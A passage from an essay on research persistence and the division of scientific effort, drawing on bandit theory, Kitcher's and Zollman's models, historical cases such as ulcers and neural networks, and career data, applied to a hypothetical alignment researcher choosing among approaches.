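This supports trying a difficult approach early in a career, but it assumes that the risky option becomes less rewarding when neglected. If other people are improving the tools for Noor's approach, or AI systems are taking over the parts that need years of practice, the approach may get easier while she works on something else, and waiting can be the better choice.

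### The cost of switching

Changing approaches takes time and effort even when no skill is lost. Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, show that no index rule like Gittins's is always best when there are switching costs. Gittins's index is convenient because it scores each option on its own. With switching costs, the value of staying with an option depends on whether one might want to return to it later, which depends on the other options.

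When switching has a cost, the option already in use is better than an otherwise identical new one. According to Banks and Sundaram, when both payoffs are certain, switching is worthwhile only if the new option yields at least *c* × (1 − *p*) more per round, where *c* is the cost of switching and *p* is the chance of another round. If Idris loses half a useful result by switching and has a 90% chance of another project each time, a new approach has to succeed at least 5 percentage points more often than his current one. If the chance of another project is only 50%, the difference has to be at least 25 points. Someone who is short of time should therefore be slower to switch, as well as slower to start something difficult.

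Switching projects can cause delays as well as take money or effort. Niño-Mora's *Computing an Index Policy for Bandits with Switching Penalties* accounts for these delays too, and gives each project one score for continuing it and another for switching to it. These scores only partly describe the best plan.

*The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that when payoffs are fixed and the horizon is very long, switching costs no longer affect the unavoidable loss, because the player needs to switch so rarely. They matter much more if payoffs can change arbitrarily. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) measures a player's shortfall against someone who picks the best single option in hindsight and stays with it. With eight times as many rounds, the unavoidable shortfall becomes a little less than three times as large without switching costs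 and almost four times as large with them.

The usual method for such problems is to divide the time into blocks and use one option throughout each block. Gan proves that a player does better by making a few switches at random moments within each block and paying most attention to results just before and after each switch. The improvement is small, though, so fixed blocks remain a reasonable choice for someone who can't easily switch in the middle of a project.

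### Related approaches and unknown ones

Gittins's result also requires the options to be independent, so that trying one reveals nothing about the others. Research approaches often aren't independent. If Noor found that a neural network's calculations don't divide into parts a person can understand, that would also make sparse coding less promising, because it looks for features a person can name.

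The most useful option to try is sometimes one that can't be the best. Russo and colleagues imagine a set of options of which exactly one pays off, plus an extra option that always pays less but reveals which one that is. Someone using Thompson sampling would never pick the extra option, because it can't be the best, and would test the others one at a time. With twenty options, that takes about ten tries on average, when trying the extra option once would have been enough. A shared collection of models with planted lies might play a similar role in alignment. It could show several groups at once which of their methods fail, even though building it doesn't itself detect deception.

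The last difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of approaches. Fershtman and Pavan (2025), in *Searching for "Arms"*, let the decision-maker search for new options at a cost, and show that searching can have its own index. At each step she either explores a known option or searches, whichever has the higher index. Whether she searches depends only on the best option she already has and on how promising the search looks. If searching stays as productive or becomes more so, she never goes back to an option she had when she last searched. If it becomes less productive, she puts the old options on hold and may return to them.

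For Noor, this means disappointment with reverse-engineering isn't enough reason to look for something new. If another known approach looks better than searching, she should try that first. In the model, she can tell what kind of option she has found as soon as she finds it. With a new research idea, she may need several months to learn even that, and those months count as search time.

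## How stubborn individuals can help a community

Idris chose between his two approaches as if nobody else were working on them. In a real field, the value of joining an approach depends on how many people are already working on it. Kitcher (1990) illustrates this in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* with a fable about chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives a single chemist the better chance. Because they are all rational, they all use it, and they still haven't found the structure.

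### Splitting twenty chemists

Kitcher gives each approach a return function, which is its chance of success when *n* people work on it. One of the functions he considers is

*p* × (1 − e^(−*kn*))

Here *p* is the chance that the approach would succeed with unlimited workers, and *k* measures how quickly extra workers help. Each newcomer adds less than the one before. Suppose there are twenty chemists, *k* is 0.2, and *p* is 0.6 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building. If at most one of the approaches can work, the community's chance of success is the sum of the two approaches' chances.

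| Chemists on crystallography | Chemists on model-building | Chance that the community succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.589 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.760 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.785 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.778 |

The twentieth crystallographer raises the community's chance of success by about 0.24 percentage points, while the first model-builder would raise it by 5.4. The best split is twelve crystallographers and eight model-builders, even though everyone agrees that crystallography is twice as promising. Sending one chemist to build models would improve the community's chance even if crystallography were forty times as promising.

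The case for splitting is weaker in a small community. With the same figures, four chemists should all use crystallography, and a fifth should build models. The case also depends on the shape of the return function. Kitcher considers a second kind, for approaches that progress slowly until they have a critical mass of workers. Suppose there are twenty chemists. If each approach needs twenty people to reach its full potential, putting everyone on crystallography gives a 0.6 chance of success, and splitting them twelve and eight gives 0.49. If each needs ten, an even split gives 0.9. So before Noor joins a neglected approach, she should ask how much a few people can do on it.

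All eight model-builders can believe that crystallography is the better approach and that their own has only a 24% chance of success with eight people on it, so none of them has to be stubborn or mistaken. But Kitcher doesn't think the distinction between believing a theory and pursuing it solves the problem on its own. A scientist who only wants true beliefs for herself has good reason to pursue the theory she thinks is true. She has a reason to pursue the rival theory only if she also cares about what the community learns and accepts that somebody has to work on the less likely theory.

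Kitcher assumes that when an approach delivers an answer, everyone can tell whether it is right. Chemists can often do this with a molecule, but alignment researchers can't yet do it with a method meant for systems more capable than the people overseeing them. So they could divide their efforts among approaches perfectly and still adopt the wrong answer.

### Credit for being first

Few people choose a career by calculating what is best for the community. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens argues that they may not need to, because science gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He explains this custom as a way of dividing effort among research programmes that benefits society.

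Suppose that only the first of the twenty chemists to find the structure gets any credit, and that everyone on the successful approach is equally likely to be first. If all twenty use crystallography, each has about a 2.9% chance of the credit. A chemist who switched to model-building would have a 5.4% chance, so chemists switch until fifteen use crystallography and five build models. Each then has about a 3.8% chance, and nobody gains by switching.

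This gives the community a 0.76 chance of success, up from 0.589 and close to the best possible 0.785. The chemists in the example are selfish and perfectly calibrated. Slightly too many stay in crystallography, because each one's chance of credit includes discoveries that the others would have made without her.

Credit works less well as an incentive where it is hard to tell who has succeeded. A researcher who shows that a method removes deception from today's models may get the credit whether or not the method works on later ones. Researchers who want credit would then spread themselves over the approaches most likely to produce impressive results soon. Rewarding only the first discoverer also gives them little reason to repeat and check each other's work, which is badly needed in a field where right answers are hard to recognise.

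### Zollman's model

Kitcher's chemists know the odds from the start, whereas researchers usually have to find them out by working on the approaches. The philosopher Kevin Zollman built a model of this in 2007 and extended it in 2010, partly to understand why doctors took so long to accept that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. It has five steps:

1. There are two methods, and nobody knows how often each one succeeds. The true rates are very close, such as 50% and 50.1%.
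2. Each scientist starts with a random opinion of each method, as if she had already seen a few successes and failures.
3. In each round she works on the method she thinks is better and tries it 1,000 times.
4. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is linked to.
5. She updates her opinions by Bayes's rule, the standard way of adjusting probabilities to evidence, and the next round begins.

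Zollman ran the 2010 version for 10,000 rounds and then checked whether everyone was using the better method. The problem is hard because the two success rates are so close that in 1,000 tries of each, the better method gets fewer successes than the worse one about 47% of the time. Nobody in the model explores on purpose, so if a run of bad luck persuades everyone to drop the better method, they stop collecting data on it and the mistake can be permanent.

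Zollman compared groups in which everyone saw all the results with groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw only her two neighbours' results. The ring groups agreed on the better method more often. When everyone sees the same misleading results, they can all drop the better method at once. In a ring, some scientists haven't seen those results and keep testing the method, and their data can later lead the others to return to it.

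He then gave the scientists stronger starting opinions. Someone who starts as if she had seen two successes and two failures expects a method to work half the time, and after three failures in a row she expects about 29%. Someone who starts as if she had seen 500 of each would drop only to 49.9%. Zollman drew these imaginary counts at random and raised the maximum from 4 to several thousand. In groups of seven, the ring was still ahead at a maximum of about 1,000. At about 3,000, it made almost no difference who saw whose results, and at the highest maximums the groups that shared everything did best. Their members were too stubborn for early bad luck to sway them, but they saw enough data to change their minds eventually.

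Rings of very stubborn scientists did badly because they saw too little data to overcome their starting opinions, and many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning that its members pursue different approaches long enough to test them and then come to agree. Either limited communication or stubbornness can produce this diversity, but the two together make the disagreement last too long.

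The stubborn scientists in this model count every result correctly, but behave as if they had also seen thousands of results that never happened. Their stubbornness helps partly because their starting opinions are random, so some are stubborn about one method and some about the other. If ten scientists each start out favouring one of two methods at random, the chance that they all favour the worse one is about one in a thousand. If they all copied their opinion from the same few teachers, that chance could be close to a half, and stubbornness would then preserve the mistake.

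### How far the result holds

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeats Zollman's simulations with a much wider range of settings. With ten scientists, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better method's success rate was 51%, and it disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups also needed less protection from bad luck. With 100 scientists and success rates of 50% and 50.1%, the groups that shared everything chose the better method 99.12% of the time. The rings always chose it, but they took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the groups that shared everything.

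Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sharing less helps only when a problem is hard because there are few researchers, little data in each round, and little difference between the methods. Alignment may be this kind of problem, since it has few researchers and few informative results. But the field may have only a few years, which makes it hard to accept learning a hundred times more slowly. Rosenstock and colleagues also find it odd to respond to a shortage of good data by sharing less of it. They would rather have researchers who keep testing a theory that looks less promising, or stricter standards for how much evidence settles a question, because everyone can then still see all the data.

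Experiments with people have given mixed results. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) describes one by Derex and Boyd in which teams of six developed technologies by building on earlier steps. Teams whose members all saw each other's innovations failed to reach the most advanced technologies, while less connected teams were much more likely to reach them. But Mason and Watts found that poorly connected groups were generally worse at solving problems.

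Gabriel and O'Connor (2022), in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, studied another kind of stubbornness, discounting results that conflict with one's beliefs. In their version of Zollman's model, a scientist who sees a colleague's results judges how likely they were under her current beliefs, then accepts them with a probability equal to that likelihood raised to the power *t*. A larger *t* makes her less tolerant. If she gave the results a 5% chance, she accepts them 5% of the time when *t* is 1, about 22% of the time when *t* is 0.5, and always when *t* is 0. She always accepts her own results.

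Groups with this bias agreed on the better method more often than groups without it, but they took longer, sometimes much longer. The bias helped little when the problem was easy. Gabriel and O'Connor also modelled a stronger bias, in which scientists reject any result they would have considered less probable than a set cut-off. Groups often split into camps that could no longer influence each other, and with a strict cut-off fewer scientists ended up believing the truth. In the milder version, every result had some chance of being accepted, so the camps eventually agreed.

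An even more stubborn scientist ignores all evidence. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner put such scientists into a network like Zollman's, where they only try to sway the others towards their view. Wu and O'Connor note that these scientists may prevent the group from ever agreeing. Rosenstock and colleagues add that densely connected groups coped better with such members than sparse ones did, the opposite of Zollman's result. So a community with a few members who can't be persuaded needs its other members to share more.

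### Stubborn opinions and stubborn work

In all these simulations except Holman and Bruner's, scientists work on whatever they currently think is best. In *The Mix Matters*, Justin, Šešelja and colleagues separately varied how scientists treat each other's opinions and how they choose what to work on. The simulated groups had 3 to 12 members, who all shared their data. Steadfast members updated on the data but ignored what colleagues concluded from it. Conciliatory members also adjusted to their colleagues' opinions, for instance by moving to the group's average.

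When everyone worked on the method they thought was best, steadfast groups, whose members held out against colleagues' opinions, found the better method more often than conciliatory groups, whose members averaged their opinions. Averaging leads all members to work on the same method, so one misleading round can send the whole group the wrong way. But when every member deliberately worked on the less favoured method just once in 200 rounds, conciliatory groups did as well as steadfast ones.

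Justin and colleagues also tried a rule called rational inertia, which Frey and Šešelja introduced in 2020. A scientist who comes to think that the other method is better keeps working on her own method for a set number of rounds, and switches only if the other still looks better then. With a wait of ten rounds, both steadfast and conciliatory groups did better than when members switched immediately, and steadfast groups still did better than conciliatory ones. With a wait of fifty rounds, the gap was small. In groups of ten, conciliatory members agreed on the better method 93.1% of the time and steadfast ones 95.7%.

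Rational inertia is very close to what Noor is trying to do. The scientist admits that her method looks worse and doesn't discount any evidence to feel better about it. She just waits a fixed time before acting on that opinion.

These results may depend on the kind of model. Šešelja, Frey and colleagues had earlier simulated scientists who explore theories and exchange arguments about them, instead of playing slot machines. In *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry*, caution about switching theories didn't always make much difference, and diversity was associated with success only under particular conditions. Rosenstock and colleagues, by contrast, think the need for some transient diversity is one of the few findings that hold in all the slot-machine models they looked at. That finding is a good reason to want more than one approach in a field, but a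 weak basis for estimating how many stubborn people the field needs.

### When success is misleading

Zollman's scientists can be unlucky, but if they try a method often enough, they learn its true success rate. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, dropped this assumption. Each of their simulated scientists collects data from an artificial world and builds a theory of it in the form of a small neural network. A scientist can measure how well a theory fits the data she has, but only Louis and Dubova can see how well it describes the world. Scientists can also copy parts of each other's theories, and how strongly they prefer to copy successful-looking theories varies between simulations.

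In 2,301 simulations, scientists consistently overrated their theories, even when they didn't learn from each other, and they overrated them more as the world became more complex. A stronger preference for copying success made theories look slightly better but didn't improve them on average. The worst quarter of theories improved and the best quarter got worse. Scientists quickly abandoned bad theories, but they converged on the same few alternatives and so missed better ones.

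Louis and Dubova also ran a computer search for the social habits that would make theories look as successful as possible. The search selected a strong preference for copying success, along with the most flexible theories allowed, which are good at fitting noise, but the theories' actual performance got worse.

Alignment researchers are in a similar position when they compare methods by their scores on today's models. If a well-connected field moves towards the highest scores, it may quickly drop its worst ideas but also lose the ones that would have worked on more capable systems. Losing the best ideas would do great harm if the field needs only one excellent method that every company could copy. But improving the worst methods may matter more if each company will rely on its own and a single failure could be disastrous.

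Stubborn researchers can keep work on an alternative going in these conditions. In Zollman's model, more testing eventually proves them right, but here they can't expect that from more testing on today's models. The field would be keeping several approaches as insurance, without knowing which it will need.

### Good groups of poor learners

In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks argue that rational individuals can form irrational groups and that irrational individuals can form rational ones. They call a way of learning good if the probability that a scientist using it chooses the best option approaches 1 given unlimited time. Several of their theorems show that a way of learning that is good for a scientist working alone may not be good for a group, and vice versa.

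Suppose a scientist picks a method at random with probability 1/*n* in round *n*, and otherwise uses the one that has done best so far. Alone, she never entirely stops exploring, and eventually finds the best method. But if she explores less when she can see more results from other people, and two colleagues share everything with her, the probability falls to 1/*n*³. She will then make only about 1.2 random choices on average, however long she works. If all three do this, the group can settle on the wrong method for good.

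In the opposite example, each scientist has a favourite method. In round *n*, she tries it with probability 1/*n*, and otherwise uses whichever method has done best so far. Alone, she may never discover a better method than her favourite, because she never tries anything else unless it already looks best. But if every method is somebody's favourite and the scientists are connected, all of them will eventually use the best one. This takes very little stubbornness, since over a hundred rounds each scientist tries her favourite out of loyalty only about five times on average.

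This supports a weaker form of the advice from Noor's supervisor. The group benefits if every approach has someone who gives it a fair trial, but that person has to be willing to use a colleague's approach most of the time if it is doing better. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also prove that a group always succeeds if its members use methods that would work in any group, even one whose other members never learn. So a good group doesn't need poor learners. The proven guarantees apply only in the long run, with no estimate of how long success will take. They also cover only what scientists do, so scientists' beliefs remain an open question.

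### Why individuals explore too little

Scientists who aren't stubborn may explore too little, even when exploration would help the community, because of a free-rider problem. Someone who tries the less promising approach bears the whole burden, while everyone who sees her results benefits. *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (Kummerfeld and Zollman, 2016) uses simulations to challenge the view that scientists do best when institutions leave them alone.

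Approach A succeeds in 50% of projects. Idris expects approach B to succeed in 44%, but a success with B would raise his estimate for it to about 63.6%. Suppose he has nine colleagues who share his estimates, and each of the ten has time for two projects. If they all stay with A, they can expect ten useful results. If Idris tries B first, he gives up 0.06 of a result on average. There is a 44% chance that his project succeeds, in which case all ten switch to B for their second project. This chance to switch is worth 0.06 of a result on average to each of them. Idris therefore breaks even, while his colleagues gain 0.54 of a result between them.

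Each of the ten would therefore rather someone else tried B, so B would go untested even if they were all reasonable, well informed and well calibrated. A researcher who wrongly thinks B is the better approach solves this problem by accident, because trying it doesn't feel like a sacrifice to her. But stubbornness is an unreliable way to get exploration done. People are stubborn about the ideas they like, which may not be the ones that most need testing, and they may keep working on B long after the results show it is worse.

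Only some members of a community need to explore. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated communities of "followers", who build on what others have done, and "mavericks", who avoid it. Mavericks made the followers more productive, and a mixture of the two was best in many kinds of research.

### Assigned exploration and belief

Simulated communities need their members to work on different approaches. In Zollman's model, this variety comes from disagreement about which approach is best, but only because each scientist works on the one she thinks is best. Wu and O'Connor point out that a community could instead agree to divide the work. Every scientist could spend a small share of her time on less promising theories, or a few laboratories could always work on them and share their findings with the rest.

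In the models, this would give the benefit of stubbornness without anyone holding a false belief, because a result is equally informative whoever produced it. This is harder in real communities. Wu and O'Connor note that scientists mostly choose their own topics, although funders can influence them. Laboratories also can't change their equipment and skills every year. People who take on unpromising work risk getting less credit, so it seems fair to compensate them. And researchers often disagree about which theories are promising, so they may not agree on who is exploring.

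The models also assume that a scientist tries a method 1,000 times with equal care whether she loves it or thinks it is hopeless. A real researcher assigned to an approach she expects to fail might do only the obvious experiments and then report that it failed. Thinking of a new experiment often takes years of caring about the problem. So assigned exploration is probably better for checking whether a known technique works than for developing a difficult idea from scratch.

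A volunteer like Noor, who chose her approach and wants it to work despite her 20%, avoids some of this. No simulation shows how hard such people work compared with true believers.

Calibrated researchers can also disagree about an approach because they have seen different evidence, like scientists in different parts of Zollman's ring. This disagreement will spread them over different approaches without anyone telling them to. Once they share all their evidence, their estimates should move closer together, and at least one of them will need another reason to stay where she is, such as neglect. Someone who stays because an approach is neglected can leave when enough other people join it or when results show that it doesn't work, but someone who overrates the approach may stay in both cases.

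## What history and career data show about persistence

The ulcer case behind Zollman's model is messier than the usual story, in which one influential study persuaded everyone to drop the right theory when a few stubborn researchers could have kept it alive. Two other cases that people cite in arguments about persistence, neural networks before 2012 and the amyloid theory of Alzheimer's disease, are also messier than they are usually told. In each case, it matters what the evidence was at the time and whether the holdouts had unusual credences or only did unusual work.

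### Stomach ulcers

Two bacteriologists proposed in 1875 that bacteria cause ulcers, and by 1900 at least four researchers had reported spiral bacteria in the stomachs of people or animals. The rival theory, that excess acid causes ulcers, appeared at almost the same time, and from 1915 its supporters could point out that antacids relieved the symptoms. In the usual history, which Šešelja and Straßer recount in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, researchers pursued both theories until 1954 without decisively confirming or refuting either.

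In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living there, and attributed earlier sightings to contamination. He used the Gram stain, which shows these bacteria poorly. A silver stain would have shown them better, but laboratories then used it mainly for nerve tissue, so his choice was normal.

Suppose a doctor in 1954 thought there was a 40% chance that bacteria lived in ulcer patients' stomachs, and a 10% chance that Palmer's method would miss them if they did. Palmer's negative result should have lowered the 40% to about 6%. Examining only 100 patients would have lowered it almost as much, because a method that couldn't detect the bacteria would have missed them in every sample. So it was reasonable to think the theory was probably false. But hardly anyone tried another stain for 25 years, which was a mistake because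 trying one would have been cheap.

Palmer's paper may not be to blame for the abandonment of the bacterial theory of ulcers. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) used computer text analysis to study what researchers wrote about the causes of ulcers in the decade before the paper. They concluded that the field had already abandoned the theory. If they are right, keeping some doctors from hearing about Palmer's result would not have saved it. That would make the ulcer story a poor illustration of Zollman's model, though it doesn't affect the model's mathematics.

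John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, best fits the picture of a lonely holdout. He began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he couldn't get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. Although he was right and persisted for years, he had almost no effect on the science.

Marshall and Warren, Fleisher's example of people who pursued an unlikely theory, were following up new evidence, so they were not holdouts in this sense. Warren first saw the bacteria in 1979, using a silver stain. A year earlier, doctors at a major conference had heard that acid treatments controlled ulcers without curing them, and that symptoms came back when treatment stopped. The two men had to resist their colleagues' confidence in the old evidence. Marshall became so frustrated that he drank a culture of the bacteria, which made him ill and inflamed his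 stomach but did not give him an ulcer. Someone who does that probably has a fairly high credence in the theory, and by then he had good reason for it. According to *Quantifying Evidence for Competing Biomedical Hypotheses*, doctors did not generally accept the theory until the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached a consensus in 1994, ten years after the pair had implicated the bacterium.

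### Neural networks before 2012

Researchers had discussed deep neural networks, which have many layers, for decades before the networks became dominant. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) explains that most people in machine learning considered them impractical on the computers available and theoretically inelegant. The first objection was fair. In the 1990s Yann LeCun's networks could read handwritten numbers on bank cheques, but on many harder problems rival methods did as well or better, with cleaner mathematics behind them.

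LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio kept working on neural networks anyway. Hinton has often explained his confidence by pointing to the brain, a network that evidently works. This is a decent reason to think that some neural network can be intelligent, but it is little help in predicting how soon anyone could build one. A sceptic in 1995 could have accepted the argument and still been right that neural networks would not overtake their rivals for another ten years. Hinton was unusually confident of eventual success as well as unusually committed to the work, and part of his disagreement with sceptics was about timing.

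In 2012 Hinton and two of his students entered a neural network called AlexNet in a contest to identify objects in photographs. The right label was missing from AlexNet's top five guesses for about 15% of the photographs, compared with 26% for the next best entry. AlexNet ran on graphics chips that companies had developed for video games, and it learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group had put together without any special commitment to neural networks.

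As with Prout's atomic weights, much of what revived neural networks came from people who weren't trying to revive them. But training a neural network took a lot of practical skill, so setting the idea aside would probably have done more harm than setting aside Prout's did. The researchers who had kept working on neural networks were ready when the chips and data arrived. Others might have succeeded without them, but probably later.

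### The amyloid theory of Alzheimer's disease

People with Alzheimer's disease have clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid beta in their brains. In 1992 the geneticists John Hardy and Gerald Higgins argued that amyloid build-up starts the disease and that the rest of the damage follows from it. They had good evidence. Hardy's group had found that some families with early Alzheimer's carry a mutation in the gene the body uses to make amyloid. People with Down's syndrome have an extra copy of that gene, and nearly all of them develop the clumps by middle age.

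Drugs aimed at amyloid then failed for about twenty years. Researchers stopped the first vaccine trial in 2002 because some patients developed brain inflammation. Later examinations showed that the vaccine had cleared amyloid clumps from some patients' brains, but those patients had still developed severe dementia. In 2010 Eli Lilly halted trials of another drug because patients who took it got worse faster than those who didn't.

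Supporters replied that the trials had started too late, since amyloid builds up for many years before symptoms appear, and that the drugs had removed too little of it. This reply protected the core of the theory in the way Lakatos described. It also led to the prediction that clearing more amyloid earlier would help.

The prediction came partly true in 2022. In an 18-month trial of about 1,800 people with early Alzheimer's, those given lecanemab, an antibody that clears amyloid, declined 27% less than those given a placebo. The difference was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and doctors disagree about whether patients would notice it. Amyloid seems to play some part in the disease, but thirty years of commitment to it have produced small benefits.

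Most Alzheimer's researchers supported the amyloid hypothesis, so neither their credence nor their effort was unusual. This kind of tenacity doesn't add variety to a field. Researchers with other theories told the journalist Sharon Begley in 2019 that grant panels and journals had turned them away for years. In the terms of Kitcher's fable, Alzheimer's research had many crystallographers and few model-builders. Nobody knows what more model-builders would have found, so it is hard to say how much the field lost by committing to amyloid.

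### The stubborn people nobody writes about

All three cases are famous, so drawing lessons from them risks survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a group by the members who remain visible. Suppose 1,000 scientists each spend twenty years on a theory that their field rejects, and 50 of them turn out to be right. If half of those 50 get a book or a chapter, but only one in a hundred of the others does, readers will find 25 stories of vindication and about ten of failure. They will think that stubborn scientists turn out to be right almost three times out of four, when the true rate is one in twenty.

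Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by writing down millions of facts and rules by hand, gets much less attention than neural networks. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 and was still working on it when he died in 2023. He was about as stubborn as Geoffrey Hinton, worked in the same field, and also had serious arguments for his approach. Cyc had some uses, but the methods that now dominate AI owe little to it.

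To know how often persistence succeeds, we would also need to count the people who gave up. Some of them left a theory that later turned out to be right, and others left a hopeless one early and did something useful instead. Hardly anyone records these decisions. The famous cases show that persistence can succeed, and something about how, but not how often. Data on thousands of careers are more useful for this because they include people who never became famous.

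### Staying put while a field changes

Bao and colleagues measured what happened to ordinary machine-learning researchers after AlexNet. They took the 5,359 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and followed their papers at those conferences until 2022.

For each researcher and year, they scored from 0 to 100 how similar the new papers were to the person's earlier ones, and called this persistence. Software compared the meaning of titles and abstracts, so someone who applied deep learning to an old problem counted as having moved away from their earlier work. The average score was about 41. For impact, they ranked each paper by citations against the other papers from the same conference and year, on the same scale. Their statistical model in effect compares each researcher with herself in other years, adjusting for general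 trends, her previous results and her collaborators.

Before 2013, persistence made no clear difference to impact. Afterwards, ten more points of persistence were associated with a citation rank about 1.8 points lower and about 0.28 more papers a year. With that increase, a researcher who had been publishing 1.5 papers a year at rank 50 would publish 1.78 at about rank 48, and her output, measured as papers multiplied by rank, would rise from 75 to about 86. Bao and colleagues found the same pattern when they multiplied the two in their data. But persistence was a poor way to produce an outstanding paper, since the chance of a year in the top tenth for impact was highest among people who had moved furthest from their old work.

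The penalty for persistence was close to zero from 2013 to 2015, then mostly grew. By 2022, ten more points of persistence were associated with a rank 2.8 points lower. Only the 2022 figure is statistically clear on its own, so the year-by-year path is uncertain. Still, people who changed direction two or three years after AlexNet seem to have lost little by waiting.

These effects are small. The full model explains about 3% of the variation in impact, and persistence alone explains less than half a percent. Bao and colleagues also matched 926 persistent researchers with 926 less persistent ones who had looked similar before 2013. The persistent ones published 0.84 more papers a year, but their citation rank was only about one point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study does not establish that persistence caused the lower ranks, although Bao and colleagues ruled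 out some other explanations. The declining popularity of people's topics, for example, accounts for about a fifth of the penalty.

Many researchers also disappeared from the data. The number publishing at the two conferences each year fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. The penalty would be slightly larger if those who left had carried on at their previous level, and there would be no penalty if none of them had any impact afterwards. Bao and colleagues consider the second assumption far too extreme, because people elsewhere kept citing the leavers' earlier papers.

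The people who had previously published the most were the least likely to change direction. They had the most to lose by changing, since continuing their existing work kept up their output. Stubbornness may also be part of the reason.

The neural-network pioneers and the researchers who stuck with rival methods after 2012 both persisted, but the field rewarded the first group and penalised the second. Bao and colleagues compared researchers whose earlier work was slightly closer to deep learning than average with those whose work was slightly further from it. After 2013 the closer group published about 0.16 more papers a year and, if anything, persisted slightly more, because they had less need to change direction. Their citation ranks were not measurably higher.

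In 2005, nobody could have distinguished the two kinds of persistence by how stubborn people were. After 2012, a public result favoured one side, and persisting against it gradually put people at a disadvantage. This is roughly what one would expect from Feyerabend's principles once a more fruitful rival had appeared.

### The cost of changing field

Across science, moving away from one's earlier work seems to lower impact. In a 2025 *Nature* study of millions of papers and patents, Ryan Hill and his colleagues measured how far researchers had moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those the same researchers had cited before. The further researchers moved, the less impact their new work had. Hill and his colleagues call this the pivot penalty. They found that it appeared in nearly every field, had grown over five decades, and also affected researchers who turned to COVID-19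 during the pandemic.

The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), which reviews an earlier version of the paper, praises the data but raises the possibility that the rewards of pivoting come at a different time and that journals' preferences have changed. It also questions the use of journals instead of fields to measure a pivot. Timing matters because, in earlier research that Bao and colleagues cite, work that combined several fields often got recognition late.

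People who change field leave behind skills, contacts and a reputation, which would explain much of the penalty, but it also affects people who have little of these to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that applicants to doctoral programmes are at a disadvantage if they want to switch discipline. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of this disadvantage, so part of it may come from evaluators' doubts about outsiders. Students who switched and got in were less likely to graduate and no more likely to have exceptional success as researchers. This is evidence against the idea that switching early is risky but gives a better chance of exceptional success.

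These findings conflict less with those of Bao and colleagues than they seem to. A researcher who switched from an older statistical method to neural networks in 2016 made a large change by Bao and colleagues' measure, which compares the content of papers. She probably went on citing many of the same conferences, so by Hill's measure she may hardly have pivoted. It could be true both that researchers usually lose a lot by changing field and that they benefit from changing method within a field when a much better method arrives. Bao and colleagues also found that people who changed direction published fewer papers, which is another kind of pivot penalty.

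Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the people who moved furthest after 2012 may also have been those whose skills transferred best to deep learning. A researcher whose skills would not transfer can't expect the same gain from moving. If Noor gave up reverse-engineering for sparse coding, she could still use most of what she knows about the inside of neural networks. She couldn't do that in agent foundations, and these studies give her a reason to expect that move to set her back more.

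### Exploring first, then focusing

The studies so far compare people who moved with people who stayed. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) looked at the order in which people move and stay. They searched for hot streaks, periods in which someone produces much better work than usual, in the careers of 20,040 scientists, 2,128 artists and 4,337 film directors, judging the scientists' papers by their citations over ten years.

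They grouped each scientist's papers into topics by shared references and measured how evenly the papers were spread across topics. Ten papers on one topic score 0, two papers on each of five topics score about 0.70, and ten papers on ten different topics score 1. The chemist John Fenn scored 0.55 before his hot streak, when he worked on many things, and 0.25 during it, when he concentrated on a way of turning large molecules into charged particles. He won a Nobel Prize for that work in 2002.

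Across many careers, a hot streak was 19.2% more likely than chance to begin when a scientist moved from varied work to focused work. It was less likely than chance to begin when varied work didn't lead to focus, or when focus didn't follow varied work. The 19.2% is a relative increase, so if the chance of a hot streak starting in some period is normally 10%, it rises to about 12%.

Scientists usually did not settle on the topic they had worked on most recently, or on the most cited or popular of those they had tried. They also tended to explore in small teams and then focus in larger ones. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that people weigh several possibilities before they commit.

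This fits results on bandit problems, in which people with enough time ahead should try uncertain options before they settle. But Liu and colleagues call the effect modest, and their evidence is correlational. Some scientists may have focused because they had already found something good, in which case the discovery explains both the focus and the hot streak. Anyone who settles on one topic after a year of dabbling may be copying a focus that came from a discovery they haven't made. The data also cover only people with long careers, so they exclude those who explored for several years, found nothing and left science.

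These results are mixed news for Noor's supervisor. They support committing fully at some point, but not to the first approach a researcher happens to learn. Noor has spent one year on one approach. The results don't settle whether she should have tried others first, but they make that a reasonable question.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

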